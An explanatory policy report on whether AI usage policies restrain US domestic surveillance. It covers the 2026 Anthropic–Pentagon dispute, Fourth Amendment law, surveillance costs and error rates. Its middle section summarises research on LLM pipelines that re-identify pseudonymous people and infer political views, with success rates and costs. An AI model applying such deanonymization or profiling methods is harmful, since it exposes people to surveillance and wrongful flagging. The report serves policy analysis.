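# Are AI developers' usage policies an effective check on domestic surveillance in the United States?

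## Background: the two kinds of limit and five test cases

Two kinds of limit apply to the US government's use of artificial intelligence to watch people inside the United States. The older kind is public law, which consists of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures and the statutes, executive orders and agency rules that govern police and intelligence work. The newer kind is set by private companies. AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say customers may not use their models for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a prohibition adds to the law only where it stops or hinders conduct that the law would not prevent.

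The question became pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out over a contract. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that any such surveillance that is lawful today is lawful only because the rules lag behind what AI can now do. As an example, he noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

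The Pentagon answered that the law already forbids what Anthropic feared. ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026) quotes the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, who wrote that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" and that the military had no interest in using AI for it. Earlier the same month, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's AI work, told reporters that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that no company should add policies beyond what Congress has passed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

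If Parnell is right, it is hard to see why Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed. In Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf asked why Anthropic would insist on an exception for unlawful surveillance when a contract for "any lawful purpose" already excludes it. It is equally unclear why the Pentagon refused a promise that would not have restricted it any further. Emil Michael explained the refusal in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026) by saying that nobody can foresee every exception that a department of three million people will need. That is a reason to dislike detailed restrictions in general, but it does not explain why this particular one mattered. The two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance", which explains much of the disagreement.

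The Pentagon then moved to shut Anthropic out of defence contracting, and Anthropic sued. Eight other companies agreed to terms the department preferred. Faiza Patel's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, in Just Security, describes deals announced in May 2026 under which they would put AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". Bang and Gallagher's Bloomberg article, *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, describes a letter Senator Ron Wyden had sent in March to Amodei and three of his rivals. He asked whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial data such as locations and browsing, because he was worried about practices that "may be technically legal".

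### The basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text so that it can summarise documents, answer questions about them and draw inferences from them. Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. The ability to read is what matters most for surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's anonymously written *All Lawful Use* gives the example of an agency that holds a month of text messages and wants those that concern a certain dissident. Software could always search for the dissident's name, but it would miss messages from people who avoided writing it. A language model can go through every message, which no agency had the staff to do.

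Bulk data means records about large numbers of people, gathered without selecting each person for a reason, such as the phone bills of everyone in a city rather than one suspect's. The government can get such data by intercepting communications, using files it keeps for other purposes, or buying it. Many data brokers sell it. These companies take information from advertising marketplaces and other commercial tracking systems, including browsing histories and the movements of phones, then repackage and resell it. Officials use the term "commercially available information" for data about people that anyone, including a government agency, can buy in this way. Wyden's letter named the Internal Revenue Service, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Customs and Border Protection as buyers of phone location data, browsing data or both, and the Defense Department has acknowledged that it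 buys such data too.

In surveillance law, a US person is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are, or one of certain US organisations. A citizen on holiday in Paris is a US person, but a foreign student living in Ohio is not. A rule about "Americans" and a rule about "domestic" surveillance can therefore protect different people, though public argument tends to treat them as the same.

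On the private side, a usage policy is a developer's published set of rules on what customers may not do with its models. In early 2026, Anthropic held that every use of Claude, in business or government, had to comply with its policy. A contract restriction is a limit written into one customer's agreement, and it may be stricter or looser than the usage policy. Michael told Pirate Wires that when he took over the AI portfolio, he found 25 pages of such restrictions.

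An all-lawful-uses clause, by contrast, lets a government customer use the model for anything the law permits. On its own, it makes the private limit the same as the public one, so every gap in the law is also a gap in the contract. The limit also changes when the law changes. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement contains such a clause, adds wording on surveillance, and refers to existing laws and department policies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who saw nothing in the published terms to stop the government from changing those policies later. OpenAI disagrees, saying its contract fixes the standards as they stood at signing.

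### What "mass surveillance" means

US surveillance law does not define "mass surveillance". The phrase does not correspond to any category the law uses, as Wittes (2026) points out in *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare. Some mass surveillance is plainly legal. For example, the Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its doors and match the faces against pictures of known terrorists. Other kinds would be what Wittes calls "wildly illegal", such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without a warrant for each individual. So the claim that mass surveillance is illegal is true of only some of the things people call by that name.

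Mass domestic surveillance, in the ordinary sense, is the monitoring or profiling of many people inside the United States without individual suspicion, however the data was obtained. An agency that buys the browsing histories of a million households and sorts the households by what they read is conducting mass surveillance, just as it would be if it wiretapped them.

The government uses the term more narrowly, leaving out two large sources of information about Americans. One is purchased data. Patel writes in Just Security that officials exclude purchases because the seller hands the data over willingly. This fits a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence which, in Bang and Gallagher's summary, said that agencies regarded data bought from brokers as "publicly available information" that they could acquire and analyse without a warrant. Michael evidently sees purchasing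 as normal business. When Amodei objected, Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet at mass scale, and asked why he could not do the same.

The other source is incidental collection, in which the government gathers Americans' communications because those Americans were in contact with a foreign target. Most public argument about it concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications through US companies without a warrant. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel explains that officials do not consider this programme mass domestic surveillance because it does not target US persons, although it collects a great many of their messages.

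It is less clear how firmly the government holds to this narrower sense. Patel herself calls the exclusion of purchased data an "unstated assumption", so to some extent she is reconstructing a definition from what officials do and deny. Astral Codex Ten offers a somewhat different reconstruction, in which officials say "gathering" when an agency takes data into a database and "collecting" only when somebody searches it. Astral Codex Ten uses this distinction to explain how a Director of National Intelligence, under oath, could answer "no" when asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. The director may or may not have had this distinction in mind, but a listener who took "collect" in its everyday sense would have come away with a false belief.

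Anthropic's own sense seems to fall between the two. In his statement, Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. According to New York Times reporting that Bang and Gallagher relay, the company agreed to let the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, use its technology on classified material collected under FISA, but balked at the collection and analysis of unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans. If that is accurate, Anthropic more or less accepted the government's exclusion of incidental collection and contested its exclusion of purchased data. That would be a much narrower limit than "no mass surveillance of Americans" suggests.

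Wittes tries several ways to make the phrase precise. Restricting it to unlawful surveillance would make Anthropic's exception redundant, which is Dorf's puzzle. Another option is to let the model work only on communications that a statute authorises the government to collect. This would allow communications collected under Section 702 but exclude those that agencies collect overseas under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order with no court supervision. Wittes finds this clever but too narrow, since it doesn't cover satellite images, bank transactions, cameras or medical records. But a ban on processing any large dataset about people would be far too broad, since it would prohibit studies of vaccination rates. He finally proposes that the ban cover covert intelligence-gathering, without a warrant or other legal process, that is meant to collect bulk data on large numbers of Americans.

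Under Wittes's proposal, surveillance is the acquisition of material, so analyzing material that the government has lawfully acquired is not surveillance. Amodei objects mainly to the analysis. He argues that the records are already on sale and each is fairly harmless, but that combining them with a model causes harm. Both views support limits on what agencies acquire, but Amodei's also supports limits on what they do with it afterwards.

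Congress may yet put the phrase into a statute. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) lists domestic mass surveillance among three uses that the bill would prohibit. In June, Slotkin expected the annual defence policy bill to absorb her proposal, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include guardrails in that bill.

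### Four tests of an effective check

The same four questions apply to a constitutional rule, a statute, a usage policy and a clause in a contract.

A limit can check only the conduct it covers. A rule about how the government may demand records doesn't restrict an agency that buys them, and a ban on "surveillance" does little if the customer and the developer understand the word differently.

For a limit to work, someone other than the people breaching it has to be able to detect the breach. Secrecy makes this hard for courts and legislators, and it may be even harder for a company whose model runs on a classified network.

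A rule that people can break without consequences is closer to a statement of values than to a limit. In response to a breach, a court might exclude evidence or order an agency to stop, and a developer might refuse a request, suspend an account or end a contract.

Limits on surveillance differ in how easily the government can remove or avoid them. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with the safeguards attached to it. He needed no one's approval to do so, whereas no president can rescind a Supreme Court ruling on the Fourth Amendment. If the government dislikes a contract restriction, it can press for new terms or buy from a competitor.

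Limits pass these tests to different degrees, and hardly any fully passes all four. Strength on one test doesn't make up for failure on another, so a prohibition with perfect coverage does little if no one can ever learn of a breach.

### Five cases

Five cases serve to try out both kinds of limit.

1. Police compel a company to hand over location records.
2. A military agency buys app location data for a city and asks a model who attended protests.
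3. An agency merges tax, benefit and immigration records and has a model flag people.
4. An agency has a model infer political views from public posts.
5. An analyst asks a model to find protest organisers in Section 702 communications.

Case 1 involves no AI and is included for comparison, because the Supreme Court has ruled twice on compelled location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Case 2 involves the same sort of information, but the government gets it in a different way. This is plausible, since the New York Times reported in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives location data aggregated from smartphones, including phones in the United States. In case 3, the government acquires nothing new, because people already gave it the records to pay tax, claim a benefit or apply for a visa. Case 4 starts from publicly available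 material, and the sensitive fact, a person's politics, may not appear in any record until the model infers it.

Case 5 adapts an example from Just Security, and its legal basis changed during 2026. The part of FISA that contains Section 702 expired on 12 June, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* noted disagreement over what a lapse would mean in practice. The programme was still running in July under earlier approvals from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme's procedures largely in secret.

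The cases also involve different agencies, which matters for the private limits because a restriction in a Pentagon contract binds only the Pentagon. As Wittes observes, no contract with the military will prevent Immigration and Customs Enforcement from using Claude to find migrants; to prevent that, Anthropic would have to refuse the agency's business. A police force or tax office that uses a model is subject to the developer's general usage policy, or to any terms its own contract substitutes for that policy.

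## What AI analysis adds to data the government already has

Agencies were combining data about people long before language models existed. Platforms such as Palantir's Gotham combined records from several sources so that analysts could work out someone's routines and contacts, a practice called "pattern of life" analysis. Patel explains in Just Security that these platforms worked mostly by linking records in different datasets that contained the same name, phone number or other identifier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government files with commercial ones.

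Record matching fails when two records share no identifier, and analysts had to sort information into categories before matching could start. A language model can work with an anonymous forum post that has no phone number attached, or with a caseworker's notes that have no column for political opinions.

A system built on such a model takes everything an agency holds on one person, in any format, and condenses it into a list of facts. It adds inferences from the records, such as the person's likely income or politics. It can also compare these lists to link records whose similar content or writing style suggests they belong to the same person. Once it has done this for everyone in the dataset, an analyst can ask in ordinary English who has a given characteristic, instead of searching by name. Patel's examples include asking who holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to join a protest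 against immigration enforcement.

How much this adds depends on the data. In case 2, the agency hardly needs a model to list the phones that were at a protest, because a simple search by place and time will do that. The model is more useful for working out who carried them. In case 3, older software could merge the tax, benefit and immigration files on a shared number, but it couldn't read the letters and interview notes in them or flag people on a loosely worded suspicion. Cases 4 and 5 depend on reading almost entirely. (Whether intelligence rules treat the request in case 5 as a query is a separate problem.)

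### Putting names to anonymous text

Removing names from a dataset does not make it safely anonymous. Researchers have shown that ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and that four records of where and when a person was are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymized Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that these attacks needed structured data or a skilled investigator with time to spare, so most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe in practice.

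Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack using models given only general instructions in plain English. They drew pools of 1,000 users, took a few ratings from one user's history, altered the scores and dates slightly, and asked the model to find that user in the pool. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the user 79% of the time, Claude 4.5 53%, and the original hand-built method 56% to 60%. With four or more ratings, every method scored above 90%. The models' main advantage was that nobody had to design an algorithm for the task, since they were not dramatically more accurate than the old one.

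The same team also had a web-connected model try to identify people from their search histories, which the old algorithm could not do. They gave it 40 histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, choosing histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The model named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources.

Several of the recent studies use 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and had a model search the web for those works. Li linked six of the interviews to specific publications, spending under 50 cents and about four minutes on each. A few of these publications were theses with a single author, which identified the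 interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues tried their own system on 33 of the scientists and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It gave no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure of these figures, because the true identities are not public.

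Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI model could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from their posts. They chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the correct answers were known. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave the model web access and a summary of each user's posts. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong one in 25, and gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Because these users had made their identities public, the success rate is probably higher than it would be for people trying to stay anonymous.

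They also searched in the other direction, starting from a LinkedIn profile and looking for its owner among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, and software turned the summaries into strings of numbers to make similar ones quick to find. A second model compared the 100 closest candidates, and a third checked the chosen match and rated its own confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold high enough that 99% of accepted matches were correct, the system still found 45% of its targets, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method. As the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, the share found at 90% precision (nine in ten named matches correct) fell only from 68% to 55%. Since every step looks like ordinary summarising or searching, the researchers doubt that AI companies could reliably detect and block such a system.

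The most recent large test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), ran 15 combinations of model and settings on 822 artificial interviews, which were generated from the public details of real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The best five combinations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, so a usage policy does little to restrict their use. Without web search, three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

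Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, and average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search. A model that refuses to identify someone may therefore still have gathered the identifying material.

Their result for the 1,250 real interviews is much lower. Using a small, cheap model, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to results on ordinary documents than the headline figures, which come from people with plenty of information about themselves online. Re-identification also matters only when the agency doesn't already have a name. The files in case 3 have names on them, so inference is the more important ability there.

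### Inferring what nobody stated

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to language models' ability to infer personal details from what people write online. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection, and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. On 520 real Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess about traits such as age, income and place of birth matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time. The researchers had labelled the profiles by reading them, so this figure measures how often the model agreed with a careful human reader. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers.

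Later work has used labels that come from the users themselves. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex on the site. It was right 85% of the time. A simpler method, which gave the model a person's whole history at once, scored 92% but failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it to process. GraphProfiler is relevant to surveillance because it stores facts about each person with links to the posts they came from, and can add new posts without rereading the old ones. A typical prediction rested on only about 3% of someone's posts, so being careful most of the time offers little protection. But the links would let a supervisor check what an inference was based on.

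The best evidence on politics, the subject of case 4, is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated whether they were Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by the partisan forum that consistently approved of their comments. GPT-4o predicted each person's party from posts on non-political subjects, taking each text separately and rating its confidence. The researchers counted only the predictions with the highest confidence. They measured performance with F1 scores, which account for both wrong labels and missed ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. With political posts, it scored only slightly higher, at 0.75 and 0.83. Posts about religion revealed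 more than posts about sport, and mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla were useful clues.

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current models may well do better. Still, the task was easier than the one an agency would face. Everyone in the sample belonged to one of two groups of equal size, and the Reddit users were committed enough to win approval from fellow partisans. Many Americans have no firm party allegiance, and "likely to organise a protest" is a much rarer and vaguer category than "Democrat".

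### What cost used to prevent

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a programme that watched civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators. It used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. At that ratio, keeping files on ten million people would have required about 150,000 agents.

Lawyers recognized that cost limits surveillance well before language models existed. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a separate opinion that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such obstacles structural privacy rights.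 They restrain the government much as a law would, but they were never enacted and disappear when the technology gets cheaper.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated that it cost $50 an hour for one FBI agent to follow someone on foot, and $250 an hour for the five agents needed to do it covertly. GPS tracking could cost as little as pennies an hour, according to Reason's report on the paper's figures, *The Surveillance State, Now at Bargain-Basement Prices*. As a rule of thumb for courts, the paper suggested that a new technique violates people's expectations of privacy if it is ten times cheaper than the one it replaces.

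They calculated only the cost of acquiring the information and deliberately left out the cost of reviewing it, which at the time still meant paying someone to read it. Language models reduce the cost of review.

As a rough illustration, suppose an agency holds 50,000 tokens of records on each of one million people. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word, so this is about 37,500 words per person. At $1 per million tokens, an AI model could read all 50 billion tokens for $50,000.

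Current prices are close to that. Anthropic's *Pricing* page in October 2026 listed these rates for work that customers submit in batches, which costs half the normal price:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading one million people's records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.50 | $25,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 | $50,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 | $100,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5 | $250,000 |

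Writing a 500-token profile of each person would add between $1,250 and $12,500. Government customers may pay slightly more. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives a batch price of $1.20 for the slightly older Sonnet 5 on Amazon's cloud for government users. At that price, the reading would cost $60,000.

If human analysts spent two hours on each person, they would need two million hours. Bankston and Soltani assume that an FBI agent works 2,600 hours a year, so the work would take 769 agents a full year. At $50 an hour, the agents would cost $100 million, or 2,000 times as much as a model at $1 per million tokens. They would cost 400 times as much as even the most expensive model in the table, far beyond the tenfold difference that Bankston and Soltani thought significant.

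The calculation leaves out the price of the data, the engineers and any secure computers. If the model also searched the web about each person, at the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid, the bill would rise to a few million dollars. An agency could reduce the bill by having a cheap model read everything and send only the interesting files to a better one. Comparing the model with 769 agents is also somewhat misleading, since no agency would have hired them for this and most of the records would have gone unread without the model.

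### Mistakes and who pays for them

Inexpensive AI analysis is not necessarily accurate. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them three facts about an invented person and asking for things like a birthday gift, a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. Another model then checked 143,616 claims in the answers. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims had no support in the three facts beyond a stereotype, and often not even that. Some of these tasks encourage invention, and an analyst would presumably ask for evidence. But the results suggest that models may be unreliable when they have little information about a person, as an agency would for many people in a large dataset. Models also seemed to make up more about people who fit a stereotype, with 45% of claims about them unsupported, compared with 37% for people who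 defied one.

AI identifications would be more useful if a model's stated confidence reliably matched its accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun and Li, 2025) found that all five models it studied overestimated the chance that their answers were right, by between 20% and 60%. Newer results are more mixed. For the six strongest combinations that Wen and Li tested, between 89% and 97% of the identifications marked as highly confident were correct. But only 44% of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were correct, compared with 97% of those it marked "very high". When DeepSeek V4 Flash lost access to web search, the share of its "very high" answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%. An agency would therefore have to test each model in the conditions where it planned to use it, including on networks with no connection to the open web.

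When the people being sought are rare, a larger share of the flags are wrong. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1,000 of the million people organise protests, and that a model flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. It would flag 900 organisers and 49,950 other people, so about 98% of the flags would be wrong. A system can reduce such errors by giving an answer only when it is confident enough. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

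That solution works for identities because there is a right answer against which to set the confidence threshold. Predictions about people often have no right answer. If a model flags someone as likely to join a protest and the person stays at home, the model may have been wrong, or the person may have changed plans. No event could settle whether someone holds "unAmerican" views. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) describes a system that predicts which posts a particular person will like next. Its predictions can be checked against what the person later likes, but the paper still warns that users may trust the system's confident mistakes.

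Such error rates may not deter an agency, because it does not bear most of the harm from a mistake. The person flagged may lose an immigration benefit, face extra questioning at the border or be placed on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. The analyst, as Just Security points out, may have more reason to fear blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. People also tend to presume that a computer's output is right. For an agency that wants to narrow a million people down to 50,000, a list on which 98% of people are wrongly flagged is still better than no list, because organisers are about 18 times as common on it as in the population.

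The usual safeguard is for a human to check each flag before anyone acts on it. In the illustration, spending two hours on each of the 50,850 flagged people would take about 102,000 hours and cost $5 million at $50 an hour, a hundred times what the machine reading cost at $1 per million tokens. As the reading gets cheaper, the checking becomes a more obvious expense to cut. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that states have deployed, including licence plate readers in the United States. One of the features it lists as having made authoritarian practices easier is that users don't comply with human oversight procedures, which makes the oversight ineffective.

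## When obtaining data is a search: the third-party doctrine, Carpenter and Chatrie

A machine can now read a million people's files for the price of a car, so the remaining obstacles are mostly legal, and the oldest is the Fourth Amendment. For present purposes, it restrains an agency only when the agency conducts what the law counts as a search, which usually requires a warrant. To get one, police must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and describe with some precision what they want to look through. If their conduct is not a search, the amendment does not require them to have a warrant or even a reason.

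### Katz and the third-party doctrine

Judges once decided whether officers had conducted a search by asking whether they had physically intruded on someone's property. The Supreme Court moved beyond that test in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a gambler's half of his calls. They never entered the booth, but the Court ruled that they had conducted a search because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion, which courts still use, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person tries to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

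In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he could not reasonably expect privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that they would pass it on. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialled on his home phone, which the phone company had recorded for the police. Under the resulting rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company.

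In the 1970s, banks and phone companies knew little about most of their customers. If courts applied the third-party doctrine literally today, almost nothing people do on their phones would have constitutional protection.

### From Jones to Carpenter

Location tracking raised a further difficulty, because people who travel in public let strangers see where they go. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. But it left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance might call for different principles.

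In *Jones* (2012), the case about 28 days of GPS tracking, the majority relied on officers having physically attached a device to the car. That reasoning doesn't help someone whose phone company holds the data. The separate opinions mattered more, because five justices agreed across two of them that such tracking invades privacy even on public roads. Justice Alito's opinion rested on the practical limits that once constrained police surveillance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that even brief monitoring can expose a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer.

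*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this thinking to records that a company holds. While investigating a string of shop robberies, police had ordered wireless carriers, without a warrant, to hand over a suspect's cell-site records, which list the towers his phone connected to. The records located him about 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search.

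In Carpenter, the Supreme Court gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine to cell-site records. The records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do, and people do not share them in any ordinary sense, since a phone generates them automatically and hardly anyone can manage without a phone. The Court was also troubled that police could look back at anyone's past movements without having chosen a suspect beforehand. It called the ruling narrow and did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

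### Chatrie v. United States

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but they had footage that appeared to show him talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find every phone that was near a certain place at a certain time. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

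The warrant sought data from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including any outside that area. They then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

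In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court on 29 June 2026, the government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. Justice Elena Kagan rejected both arguments for the majority. The amount of information obtained doesn't determine whether there was a search, since an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A short time window also gives little protection when officials can choose it afterwards from a database of everywhere a person has been.

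On whether users had chosen to share their location, Kagan noted that Google prompted them repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Nearly everything on a smartphone also requires the user to opt in to something. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

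Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion, giving it a majority of five. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result, making the decision 6–3. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) uses the 6–3 count, while the law professor Orin Kerr refers to five justices in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. Kerr adds that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

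Gorsuch would discard the *Katz* test and ask whether the government had searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the words the amendment uses. He thought the location records were Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised disclosure.

The three dissenters did not fully agree with one another. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have decided the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Alito therefore wrote only for himself when he warned that the new rule has no clear stopping point.

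The majority left the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, which depends on whether police had probable cause and a precise enough description at each of the three steps. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The Court also didn't decide whether prosecutors could use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, and it preserved the exception that lets police act without a warrant in an emergency.

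For several years, Google did more than the courts to limit police use of geofence data. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the company demanded warrants for this data before any court required them. It objected to 3,000 signed warrants as too broad, and the police did not pursue the matter in 2,500 of those cases. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. An AI developer whose customer already has the data is in a weaker position than Google, which held the data and could refuse to hand it over.

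### What survives of the third-party doctrine

Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as sharply limiting the third-party doctrine. Gorsuch wondered whether his colleagues meant to give the doctrine a "quiet burial", at least for information that people share through smartphone apps. However, the majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and its formal holding concerns the location of mobile phones.

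Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, which can be as revealing as a map of someone's movements. Yet he considered them still squarely within the third-party doctrine. Kagan's remark about ordinary phone use points the other way, and she compared Location History to emails, photos and calendars that users regard as their own. Lower courts will have to decide which reading prevails. The answer matters a great deal for AI analysis, because a language model can extract more information from a person's searches and purchases than from a list of coordinates.

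### The mosaic argument

The *Jones* opinions and *Carpenter* draw on what lawyers call the mosaic theory. It can be set out in four steps:

1. One sighting of a car on a public road tells an observer very little, and the driver can't reasonably expect it to stay private.
2. Hundreds of sightings together show things that no single one does, such as where the driver sleeps and worships.
3. People reasonably expect that nobody will assemble such a record, because until recently it would have cost too much.
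4. Assembling the record is therefore an intrusion in its own right, even if collecting each piece was not.

The experiments in which a model guessed people's party from posts about religion or sport support the second step. They also suggest that the argument applies to much more than location.

The third step is weaker. If people expect privacy only because compiling information is expensive, they may stop expecting it once everyone knows that compiling has become cheap. Gorsuch has complained that nobody can say whether the *Katz* test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect. The majority answers that courts should preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. On that view, cheaper surveillance is a reason for more legal protection.

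Critics also object that the theory sets no threshold for how many sightings amount to a search, if one does not and a thousand do. Kagan made a similar complaint about the government's proposed grace period for short-term tracking. She asked whether police who could freely obtain six hours of data could take 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the way courts judge a search, which is by what officers do at the outset and not by what it turns up, because it allows a series of innocent observations to become a search partway through.

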